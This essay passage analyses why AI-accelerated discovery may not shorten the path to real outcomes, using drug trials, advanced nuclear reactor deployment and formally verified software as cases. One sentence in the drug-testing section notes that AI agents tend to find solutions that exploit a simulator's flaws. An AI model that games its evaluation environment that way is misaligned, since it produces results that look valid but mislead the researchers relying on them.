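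Some of that paperwork takes little work. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and separate evidence that a reviewer spends about six hours on each round. An AI that wrote the review would save those six hours, but changing how journals organise the process would save more.

According to the abstract, all eight experts identified the scientific community's assimilation of new tools as a critical bottleneck. Their survey answers were a little milder, with two calling it a crucial limit, four a major one and two a moderate one. Five of the eight rated coordination among stakeholders as only a moderate limit. Eight people are too few to settle much, and they were judging research projects that ended with publication. Such projects need less coordination than getting a treatment to patients does.

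The estimates stop at publication, so a tenfold speedup in research would speed up medicine by less than tenfold. If research takes a third of the time needed to get to an approved drug, making it ten times faster makes the whole path 1.43 times faster.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Faster thinking also produces more ideas to test. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it in the physical world stays high. They warn that without large investments in laboratories and other infrastructure, automated ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

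Materials science already has such a backlog. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. Channing and Ghosh (2025) report in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that outside researchers had made 736 of them, about one in 3,000. The low share is not a problem in itself, since nobody needs to make every predicted crystal, but someone has to choose which ones are worth making.

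An AI could try to avoid physical tests by searching existing medical records or running simulations. But medical records mainly show which things occur together, and finding out whether a treatment causes an improvement usually requires an experiment. Simulations let a researcher change one thing at a time, but they are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's flaws. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using both records and simulations to discard weak ideas before the expensive tests begin.

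The supply of volunteers also limits medical trials. Treatments that AI tailors to small groups of patients could make this worse, because each trial would have fewer people to recruit from. Some communities distrust researchers or live far from trial sites, and better molecular design would not help with either problem.

Testing can become cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But the history of drug development suggests better tools alone may not be enough. OpenAI reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, even though DNA sequencing improved a billionfold. Tomašev and colleagues point to the rising cost of trials and the growing number of existing drugs that a new one has to beat.

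### Do better designs shorten testing?

Amodei accepts that intelligence has limits. In his essay he lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints from human society and the laws of physics. He nevertheless expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. (His powerful AI can also give directions to people and do any other job that someone could do from a computer, so this is not a forecast for science-only AI.)

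In his view, the usual bottleneck calculation treats trials as more fixed than they are. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need very many patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. A common statistical rule of thumb supports him. It says a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each of two groups, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. An effect of 0.2 requires about 400 patients per group, while an effect of 0.8 requires about 25.

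Amodei also points out that regulators have faster routes for drugs with large effects. He says mRNA vaccines won approval in nine months and that about two months would arguably have been enough. The nine-month figure matches the time from Moderna's first dose to its emergency authorisation. He adds that medicines usually get used once they exist, unlike some other technologies.

In a 2026 interview, he suggested that trials might take one year as AI gets better at designing drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. A drug that is almost certain to work may still need years of testing if its benefit takes years to appear.

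Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs unusually well in rats, and 83.7% of those that reach Phase 3, the large final trials, succeed at that stage, compared with an average of 57.8% across diseases. Yet a Phase 3 osteoporosis trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

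A trial could instead measure bone density, which changes sooner than the number of fractures. Teslo says it took 12 years to get bone density qualified as a measure for these trials, mainly because the data was scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory process was slow. An AI could have analysed the data quickly, but only after the companies shared it.

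The shorter trials that Amodei expects have not appeared since 2024. The consultancy Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that trial timelines grew by more than a third over the past decade. According to Santoro (2026), AI has transformed the search for molecules, but this "was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine". The first sizeable group of AI-designed drugs, including the lung treatment rentosertib, reached Phase 3 only in 2026. This evidence doesn't fairly test Amodei's larger forecast, though, because its five to ten years start when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen in 2026 at the earliest.

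Axios reports a more modest estimate, that AI tools could cut the clinical phase by more than 20%. In a 12-year project with eight years of trials, a 20% cut in trial time would save 1.6 years, while instant design would save four.

### Why the chance of success matters

Better designs can reduce the number of failed trials even if they don't shorten each trial. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. Suppose each candidate takes four years to design and eight to test, and failures take as long as successes. If a share q of candidates succeed, a company needs an average of 1/q candidates, or 12/q project-years, for each approved drug.

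| Change | Project-years per approved drug |
|---|---|
| None: 10% succeed | 120 |
| Instant design, 10% succeed | 80 |
| Ordinary design, 20% succeed | 60 |

On these assumptions, raising the success rate from 10% to anything above 15% saves more work than making design instant. In reality, failed drugs often leave trials early, which makes design time more important. If failures spend an average of four years in trials, the starting figure is 84 project-years, and either making design instant or doubling the success rate reduces it to 44.

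These figures are years of work, and companies test many candidates at the same time. With ten independent candidates in trials, the chance of at least one success is 65% if each has a 10% chance, and 89% if each has a 20% chance. Doubling the success rate makes at least one success much more likely, but each successful drug still spends eight years in trials. Instant design would start those trials four years earlier, which is a separate advantage for someone working to a deadline.

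A science-only AI could in principle improve these odds, because predicting what a molecule will do to someone's liver doesn't require knowing what that person thinks or wants. But Teslo warns that AI cannot learn to make such predictions reliably from cells and animals alone. It needs much more data from early human trials, which regulators must allow and patients must volunteer for.

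## What happens to AI-discovered drugs after discovery?

By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). A few such drugs are now in Phase 3 trials. The best documented is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, and its history shows how the time AI saved compares with the time that remains.

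### What counts as AI-discovered

A company may call a drug AI-discovered because software picked its target (the protein the drug acts on), designed the molecule, or found a new use for an existing compound. For rentosertib, software chose the target and designed the molecule. REC-4881 is an older Takeda compound. Recursion Pharmaceuticals licensed it after an AI system identified its mechanism as promising for a disease in which people develop hundreds of precancerous polyps in the bowel, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice.

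Whether Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* dates the software company's work on the drug with Nimbus Therapeutics to 2016. The two companies relied on physics-based calculations, and AI did not discover their target, TYK2. Bristol Myers Squibb won approval for its own TYK2 drug in 2022. But Takeda's programme head told Dermatology Times that AI massively increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen.

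Counts of AI-discovered drugs differ because official trial registries don't record whether a company used AI, so each researcher has to decide which drugs qualify. Jayatunga and colleagues found 75 that had entered human trials since 2015, including vaccines and repurposed drugs. Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, counted 117 at 63 companies in 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). An industry tracker put the number above 173 early the same year. Some of the increase is surely real, but comparing these totals is a poor way to measure it.

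### Rentosertib from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine found the drug. A program called PandaOmics combined molecular data from patients' tissue with maps of protein interactions and text from publications, clinical trials and grant applications. It ranked possible targets, keeping only novel ones from one class of enzymes that a small molecule could act on. The top result was TNIK, which nobody had studied as a treatment target in IPF. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov,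 dates this result to the end of 2019.

Insilico tested its method by training it on older data and checking whether it predicted which targets later interested drug companies. That is partly a prediction about what researchers will do, so a science-only AI built the same way would acquire a very limited model of human behavior.

A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape scientists already knew. Chemists made and tested some of them. The early versions bound tightly to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design fixed these problems. Going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months, so the candidate would have been ready around the middle of 2021.

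Phase 1 trials test whether a drug is safe and how the body processes it. One trial of rentosertib involved 78 healthy people, and a separate trial in China had similar results.

The next trial, Phase 2a, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and patients could stay on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air someone can force out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

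Side effects were about equally common in every group, according to a July statement from Insilico Medicine (2026). *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium as rare side effects. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the average a lot, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years.

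*Nature Medicine* published these results in 2025. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had received a dose. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo over 52 weeks of treatment in 320 patients at 47 centres in China.

### Where the remaining years go

The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if the trial goes well. Insilico's own timetable, which Proffitt reports, uses the full four:

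| Step | Planned dates | Months | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Organisational |
| Treating the last patients, analysing results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 | Biological |
| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 | Organisational |
| Regulator's review | March to September 2030 | 6 | Regulatory |

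Recruitment takes more than half the time. Each centre has to enrol about seven patients in 26 months, or roughly one every four months. Recruitment is slow partly because the disease is rare. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate of about seven new cases a year per 100,000 people in the United States. Patients must also be over 40, have reduced lung volume and accept that they may get a placebo for a year.

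If twice as many centres each recruited at the same rate, they could finish in 13 months, and approval could come in August 2029 instead of September 2030. That would save about as much time as AI saved in discovery, by the smallest estimate. But someone would have to find 47 more hospitals, agree contracts with them and train their staff, and a science-only AI could do little of that.

The year of treatment is harder to shorten because lungs scar slowly in IPF. In psoriasis, doctors can see within a few months whether the skin has cleared, so the trial that compared zasocitinib with Bristol Myers Squibb's drug could measure its main results at week 16. A science-only AI might help with IPF by finding an early chemical sign in the blood that reliably predicts later lung function. Regulators would then have to accept that sign as evidence, a step that took 12 years for bone density in osteoporosis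 trials.

It has already taken more than five years to get from the finished candidate in 2021 to the first Phase 3 patient, although patients in the Phase 2a trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Some of that time went to animal safety studies, manufacturing, setting up trials, recruiting patients and analysing the results.

Insilico puts conventional early discovery at 2.5 to 4 years, so an 18-month search saved 12 to 30 months. If approval comes on schedule, getting from target to approval will have taken nearly 11 years instead of roughly 12 to 13, a reduction of 9 to 19%. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 10 to 15 years as normal for a new drug, so 11 years is still within the usual range. Zhavoronkov told reporters that AI speeds up the work before a candidate exists, but that development after that point moves at the usual pace.

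At least half of the people who learned they had IPF in September 2026 will probably have died by September 2030. Those still alive may not get the drug immediately, because every Phase 3 centre is in China and regulators elsewhere may want further trials. The two older IPF drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, are also about to become cheaper as their patents expire. Drug Discovery News reports that this would make them hard to displace, even though their benefits are limited.

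### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises the most widely cited success rates, which come from Jayatunga and colleagues. The historical rates below are from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with so few drugs.

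| Stage | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Historical rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% | 68–97% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 40% | 12–74% |

At face value, 35% of AI-discovered drugs would get through Phases 1 and 2, compared with 16 to 26% of drugs in the past. The whole advantage comes from Phase 1. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes this to what each phase tests. Success in Phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether acting on the target helps patients, which AI has not yet made easier to predict.

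Bender and colleagues say that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and types of molecule, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If so, some of the Phase 1 advantage comes from choosing easier problems. A fair test would compare AI-discovered drugs with conventional drugs aimed at equally familiar targets.

The Phase 2 figure is too uncertain to support either optimism or pessimism. It comes from ten drugs, too few to distinguish a method that raises the success rate by half from one that halves it, and the sample was not random. More data is arriving slowly. Of the 117 drugs in the 2026 count, 60 had completed Phase 1 but only eight had completed Phase 2, and completing a trial does not mean the drug worked.

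### The other leading candidates

Zasocitinib is closest to approval. In a head-to-head trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients by week 16, compared with 13.9% for Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), according to principal investigator Stein Gold (2026) in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. The FDA plans to decide in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports. Approval then would come about 11 years after Nimbus and Schrödinger began collaborating, even though they were working on a known target and psoriasis trials produce results quickly.

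In December 2025, before Insilico's Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, Generate:Biomedicines began a Phase 3 trial of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that it engineered with AI. That trial and a sister trial are due to enrol about 1,600 people. Insilico nevertheless describes its rentosertib study as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. REC-4881, which is at an earlier stage, reduced patients' polyps by a median of 43% over three months, and its current trial should finish in 2027. Insilico is also testing garutadustat for inflammatory bowel disease in Phase 2.

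Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, had not put a drug into human trials by mid-2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected trials by the end of 2025 and later revised his estimate to the end of 2026.

Several early candidates have failed:

- Exscientia and its Japanese partner took less than a year to find DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, compared with an industry average of about four and a half. It entered trials in January 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to do so. The developers dropped it after Phase 1, even though *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety results as favourable.
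- BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 proved safe in 2023 but missed its targets for itch and inflammation.
- Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, VRG50635, did not get past Phase 1. A blood marker of nerve damage that should have fallen went up.
- Schrödinger stopped its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients.
- Recursion gave up REC-994, for abnormal blood vessels in the brain, in May 2025 after disappointing later results.

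BEN-2293 and VRG50635 fit the idea that AI designs usable molecules more reliably than it identifies what will help patients. SGR-2921 shows that the molecules can also be dangerous. DSP-1181 is harder to classify, since companies also drop drugs because of competition or a change in strategy.

### What regulators have changed

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on using AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It drew on more than 500 applications with AI components that the agency received between 2016 and 2023. The guidance does not cover AI used only in early discovery, such as the software that found TNIK. Principles for good AI practice in drug development followed in January 2026.

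These documents may make companies more confident about using AI in their applications, but they do not reduce the number of patients a trial needs or how long each patient takes the drug. They also have not visibly created a faster route for AI-discovered drugs. Zasocitinib is going through priority review, an existing procedure for speeding up promising applications, and the FDA's decision is due about six months after the review began. Insilico has also allowed six months for its regulator to review rentosertib. Even an instant decision would remove only an eighth of the four years between the first Phase 3 patient and approval.

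### Does better discovery shorten the path or widen it?

If Insilico's comparison with conventional discovery is fair, AI saved one to two and a half years on rentosertib. AI may have a larger effect by letting a company start more drugs at once. By July 2026, Insilico had nominated 31 candidates, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials. Historically, about 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval, so about one of the 13 would be expected to succeed. If AI-discovered drugs really do better in Phase 1 and no worse than usual in later phases, the number might be closer to two.

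Putting more drugs into trials can also slow individual trials. Trials for the same rare disease recruit from the same patients, so a second drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in Phase 3 could slow the first one's trial.

More approvals would not guarantee more use. Bristol Myers Squibb expected Sotyktu to be a blockbuster when it launched in 2022, but pharmaphorum reports sales of only $291 million in 2025. Zasocitinib clears more patients' skin than Sotyktu and may sell much better. AI has sped up the start of drug development and put more candidates into trials, but no one has yet shown that more of them reach patients.

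## Why do advanced nuclear reactor designs stall?

The first order for a new kind of reactor is very hard to get. The power company has to commit billions of dollars before anyone knows what the plant will cost or how well it will run, whereas a drug company can abandon a disappointing drug after a small trial. As a result, some kinds of reactor that engineers have understood for decades still have almost no customers.

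*NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors*, a 2023 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes advanced reactors as fission reactors that may improve significantly on the latest generation and may involve first-of-a-kind designs. Many of them cool the core with gas, liquid metal or molten salt instead of water. Others, called small modular reactors, use water but are much smaller than conventional reactors, so that a factory could make most of their parts.

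Most of the ideas behind advanced reactors are old. An American reactor cooled by liquid metal generated electricity in 1951. In November 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the construction of a gas-cooled plant, calling it the first such permit in nearly 60 years (NRC, 2026). But the adoption gap is shorter than the earliest dates suggest, because some early plants worked poorly. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado, broke down so often that its owner closed it in 1989.

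### What it took to license NuScale's reactor

The American company NuScale designed a small water-cooled reactor and applied for certification at the end of 2016. The application had 12,000 pages, plus more than two million pages of supporting information. According to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, the company spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application.

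NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, making it the seventh cleared for use in the United States and the first small reactor design (Fortune, 2023). About 29 of the 73 months between application and certification came after the safety review, while the NRC turned its approval into a formal rule.

Regulation probably accounted for less than half of the $500 million. NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) discusses an $800 million figure for licensing another reactor and explains that most of it would go to the designer's own development and testing. Still, NRC staff spent an average of 179,395 hours on each of six design certifications, about 100 years of work for one person.

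According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022), unfinished engineering caused much of the extra work on NuScale's application. When the company applied, it had not completed the piping design or the tests of an important valve in the emergency cooling system. Later tests led to design changes, which the staff had to review. NuScale also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer each question, and missed that deadline about 30% of the time. The NRC also criticised itself for splitting the review among many specialists, who did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor.

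A science-only AI could have helped with much of this by completing the piping calculations before NuScale applied and perhaps by predicting the problem with the valve. Someone would still have had to test the valve, and the rule-making would still have taken 29 months.

### Why the Utah project ran out of buyers

NuScale's first customer was going to be Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems (UAMPS), which supplies electricity to local utilities in the western United States. In October 2020 the US Department of Energy promised $1.36 billion towards a plant in Idaho. UAMPS then needed utilities to sign agreements to pay for shares of the plant's capacity.

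The subscription figures below come from a federal audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Department of Energy’s Oversight* (2026). The prices come from Schlissel's *Small Modular Reactor update* (2022) and *Eye-popping new cost estimates released for NuScale small modular reactor* (2023).

| Date | Planned capacity (MW) | Subscribed (MW) | Share subscribed | Target price per MWh |
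|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 720 | 118 | 16% | $55 |
| November 2021 | 462 | 116 | 25% | $58 |
| March 2023 | 462 | 120 | 26% | $89 |

The price rose mainly because the estimated construction cost went from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The price would have been even higher without about $4 billion in federal subsidies.

But the project was short of buyers even when the target price was $58. Project officials told the auditors that utilities hesitated mainly because the plant might cost more or open later than planned. Only building the plant could settle that question, but the project needed loans to build it, and it needed subscriptions for the plant's entire capacity as collateral for the loans.

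UAMPS's project company planned to find more buyers through "proactive engagement with potential subscribers". Between November 2020 and March 2023, total subscriptions grew by 17 megawatts. The attempt at persuasion failed because the utilities were worried about the cost, and they were right to be. A more skilful negotiator might have found someone to take on the risk of cost overruns, but could not have removed the risk.

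UAMPS and NuScale cancelled the project in November 2023, after the government had spent $183 million on it. The auditors think closer supervision might have changed the outcome, but the Department of Energy calls their assessment "flawed and overly critical".

Buyers also have a reason to let somebody else go first. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 10% each time the number built doubles. If the first costs $1 billion, the eighth will cost $729 million, so everyone would rather buy the eighth. The Department of Energy could find only one organisation willing to pursue the NuScale plant, and agreed to pay more than its share of the early costs to get the project started.

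### Fuel and skilled workers

NuScale's reactor runs on ordinary fuel, in which up to 5% of the uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Many other advanced designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), in which the uranium-235 share is between 5% and 20%. Richer fuel allows a smaller core or a longer time between refuellings. Russia used to be the only commercial supplier of HALEU. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TerraPower lost its source of fuel and so postponed its first plant in Wyoming by at least two years.

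American HALEU supply is growing slowly. The enrichment company Centrus will supply HALEU for up to five reactors designed by the start-up Oklo, but deliveries won't start until 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). The French company Orano plans a large enrichment plant in Tennessee. Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026) reports that the plant is designed to enrich uranium to at most 10%, so richer fuel would need a separate facility later. Enrichment companies would like to see reactor orders before they build plants, but power companies would like to see a fuel supply before they place those orders.

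Skilled workers are scarce for a similar reason. American companies have started and finished only two large power reactors this century, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, so few crews have recent experience. In September 2026 the lead contractor, Bechtel, left TerraPower's Wyoming project. TerraPower now has to find another company to manage engineering and construction, but it still expects to open the plant in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). The regulator, the NRC, has also been losing people, with 117 hired and 290 lost in the 2025 fiscal year.

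### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told the Department of Energy to get three advanced reactors to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

The department met this target through a pilot programme with ten companies. Reactors from Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics reached criticality in June, and the department announced a third, from Deployable Energy, on 1 July. Aalo Atomics followed on 4 July itself. Getting from an order to working reactors took about 13 months, which shows how fast engineers can build a small test reactor when the government authorises it directly and nobody has to sell its power.

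The Antares, Valar and Aalo tests ran at zero power, meaning the reactors made too little heat to generate electricity. Achieving criticality is weak evidence that a reactor will be cheap or reliable, since Enrico Fermi's team did it in Chicago in 1942. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) cites experts who said it could be years before small reactors supply a meaningful amount of electricity.

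Licensing has become much faster. The NRC approved a second NuScale design, with more powerful modules, in less than two years, according to Power Magazine's *NuScale’s 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order*. In 2023 it gave Kairos Power permission to build a test reactor. In 2026 it issued construction permits for TerraPower's plant, for a small reactor at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River site after a 14-month review, and for four X-energy gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas.

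These reviews went better than some observers had feared. Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* had argued that if a fairly conventional water-cooled reactor was so hard to license, unfamiliar designs would be harder. However, a construction permit does not allow a company to run a reactor, so X-energy's plant will still need an operating licence.

Dow also hasn't decided whether to build the Texas plant. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), the company is expected to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, with power in the early 2030s if the project goes ahead. NuScale's second design likewise had no firm order when the NRC approved it, and NuScale had lost its Utah customer more than a year earlier.

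Technology companies may be better first customers than small-town utilities, because they have more money and urgently need electricity for data centres. Google agreed in 2024 to buy power from a series of Kairos reactors, and Amazon invested in X-energy the same year. Meta agreed in January 2026 to support new TerraPower plants. These deals make it easier to raise money, but they do not supply HALEU fuel or replace a contractor.

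Removing one obstacle often achieves little because a project has to get past several. Suppose there are five (licensing, finance, fuel, labour and a first customer) and the project has an 80% chance with each. If the chances are independent, it has a 33% chance of getting past all five, and solving one completely raises this only to 41%. In practice the obstacles affect each other. A firm order from a rich customer might also help with finance and fuel, but a late fuel supply can make lenders and customers nervous about a plant that already has its permit.

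### Building times in China

China offers a rough test of how much depends on institutions, because it has built some of the same designs as the United States. The AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor from the American company Westinghouse, was slow to build in both countries while the design was still unfamiliar. The first one in China, at Sanmen, took about nine and a half years from first concrete to commercial operation in 2018. The first in the United States, at Vogtle, took a little over ten years and opened in 2023.

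China's first commercial-scale pebble-bed reactor, a gas-cooled type similar to X-energy's, took even longer: 11 years. By contrast, China built its first Hualong One, a large reactor based on designs its engineers already knew well, in under six years. Steady orders from state-owned companies keep crews and suppliers busy, so each project can use what people learned on the last one. South Korea has also kept building reactors, and TerraPower is now buying some of that experience. It has hired Doosan Enerbility to make important equipment (World Nuclear News, *Doosan Enerbility contracted for Natrium components*, 2026) and announced an agreement with the builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction (TerraPower, 2026).

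If repetition makes construction fast, a stream of better designs could slow it down. A science-only AI might improve a reactor every year, but each improved version would be partly new to the regulator, the suppliers and the builders. The NuScale project ran into this problem. The NRC certified a 50-megawatt module in 2023, but by then the Utah plant was going to use 77-megawatt modules, which needed their own approval.

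### Would a better design be enough?

The estimated cost of the Utah plant rose by 75%, even though it was the kind of small reactor that supporters expect to be cheaper. They argue that the old designs stalled because they were too expensive and complicated, and that better engineering will fix this. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* quotes an estimate that designs like NuScale's need 80% less civil works, such as excavation and concrete, than a traditional nuclear plant. If civil works make up 30% of the cost of a traditional plant, this would save 24% of the total.

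Factory production also needs many orders. A $500 million factory adds $125 million to the cost of each reactor if it makes four, and $5 million if it makes 100. Somebody has to pay for the factory before the orders exist, so some of the risk of going first moves from the power company to the manufacturer.

| Obstacle | What better engineering could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
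| Licensing | Finish the calculations early and simplify the safety systems | Review the evidence and issue permits |
| Finance | Make plants cheaper and smaller | Lend money before the first plant has run |
| Fuel | Use ordinary fuel | Build enrichment plants for designs that need HALEU |
| Labour | Move work from the site to a factory | Train builders, factory staff and operators |
| First customer | Reduce the loss if the project fails | Accept the remaining risk |

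Engineering can sometimes remove work that looks purely political. X-energy coats each particle of its fuel to hold in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. The company expects this to shrink the radius of the emergency planning zone around the plant from 16 kilometres to 400 metres, which would reduce the zone's area by a factor of 1,600. Far fewer towns would need evacuation plans, so fewer residents would have a reason to object.

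Making reactors smaller could help even more, since solar panels spread partly because a buyer could start with one roof. The Utah plant needed subscriptions for 462 megawatts to get its loans. A large company could buy a $50 million reactor with its own money and absorb the loss if the project failed. However, very small reactors usually produce more expensive electricity, because the cost of guards, operators and licensing is spread over less power. An AI that found a way to avoid this extra expense would make first customers much easier to find, though they would still need a licence, fuel and people to run the reactor.

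## Why is formally verified software still rare?

Formally verified software should spread more easily than a new kind of reactor, because it needs no fuel or construction crew and anyone can copy it almost for free. Verified code already runs inside the Firefox browser and the Linux operating system, but most other software is unverified. The most obvious reason used to be that proofs took so much labour to write. In 2026 AI began doing much of that work, which makes the other obstacles easier to see.

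### A very small verified program

A program can put two whole numbers, a and b, in order by returning (a, b) if a ≤ b and (b, a) otherwise.

To verify the program, someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. A first attempt might require that the first number returned is never larger than the second. The proof has two cases. If a ≤ b, the program returns (a, b), which meets the condition. Otherwise b is smaller than a and the program returns (b, a), which also meets it. A proof checker, a fairly small program, confirms that every step follows the rules of logic. The proof covers every possible pair of numbers, which testing even a million pairs would not do.

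This specification is too weak, however, because a program that always returned (0, 0) would satisfy it too. The author also has to require that the program return the same two numbers it received. The checker cannot detect the omission, because the proof of the weaker statement is valid.

The proof also depends on an accurate model of the computer. Suppose the program checks whether a ≤ b by testing whether a − b ≤ 0. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but programs often store whole numbers in 32 bits, and a result that is too large can wrap round and become negative. If a is 2 billion and b is −2 billion, the difference of 4 billion becomes about −295 million, and the program returns the numbers in the wrong order. A proof based on ordinary arithmetic would not reveal this error, or any mistakes in the processor or in the compiler, the program that translates source code into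 machine code. The specification may also be wrong, for example if the user wanted the larger number first.

### What people verified before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code, and took 20 person-years of work.

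CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that translating a program does not change what the program does. Without such a guarantee, a mistake in the compiler can make safe source code unsafe. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the labour at about three person-years, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts it at six, perhaps because the higher estimate includes later work.

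HACL*, a cryptography library, is probably the verified code that reaches the most people. Researchers and PhD students wrote 245,000 lines of verified source code over many years, and their tools turned it into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Firefox and Linux use parts of it. Firefox's developers chose to include the verified code, so the browser's users got it without having to make any decision themselves.

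Verification can also improve a design while it is still a draft, when fixing it is much easier than replacing software already in use. Engineers were still drafting TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, when verification helped find an attack that would have let someone impersonate a user.

### Where errors survive

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found over a dozen bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems for keeping data consistent across several computers, as *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) recounts. Most were where verified code met unverified code, for example in handling network messages and files. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to coordinate. But the three projects had not reported any bugs in the original protocols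 either, so the proofs may have removed fewer mistakes than one would expect.

HACL* has a similar record. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the team found mistakes in the specifications twice in nine years of use. Users more often found bugs in the about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different kinds of computer.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a tougher test, in which Claude helped attack a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Across 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors. The test found two bugs, both outside the part the proofs covered. One was in the supporting software used by every program written in the proof language Lean.

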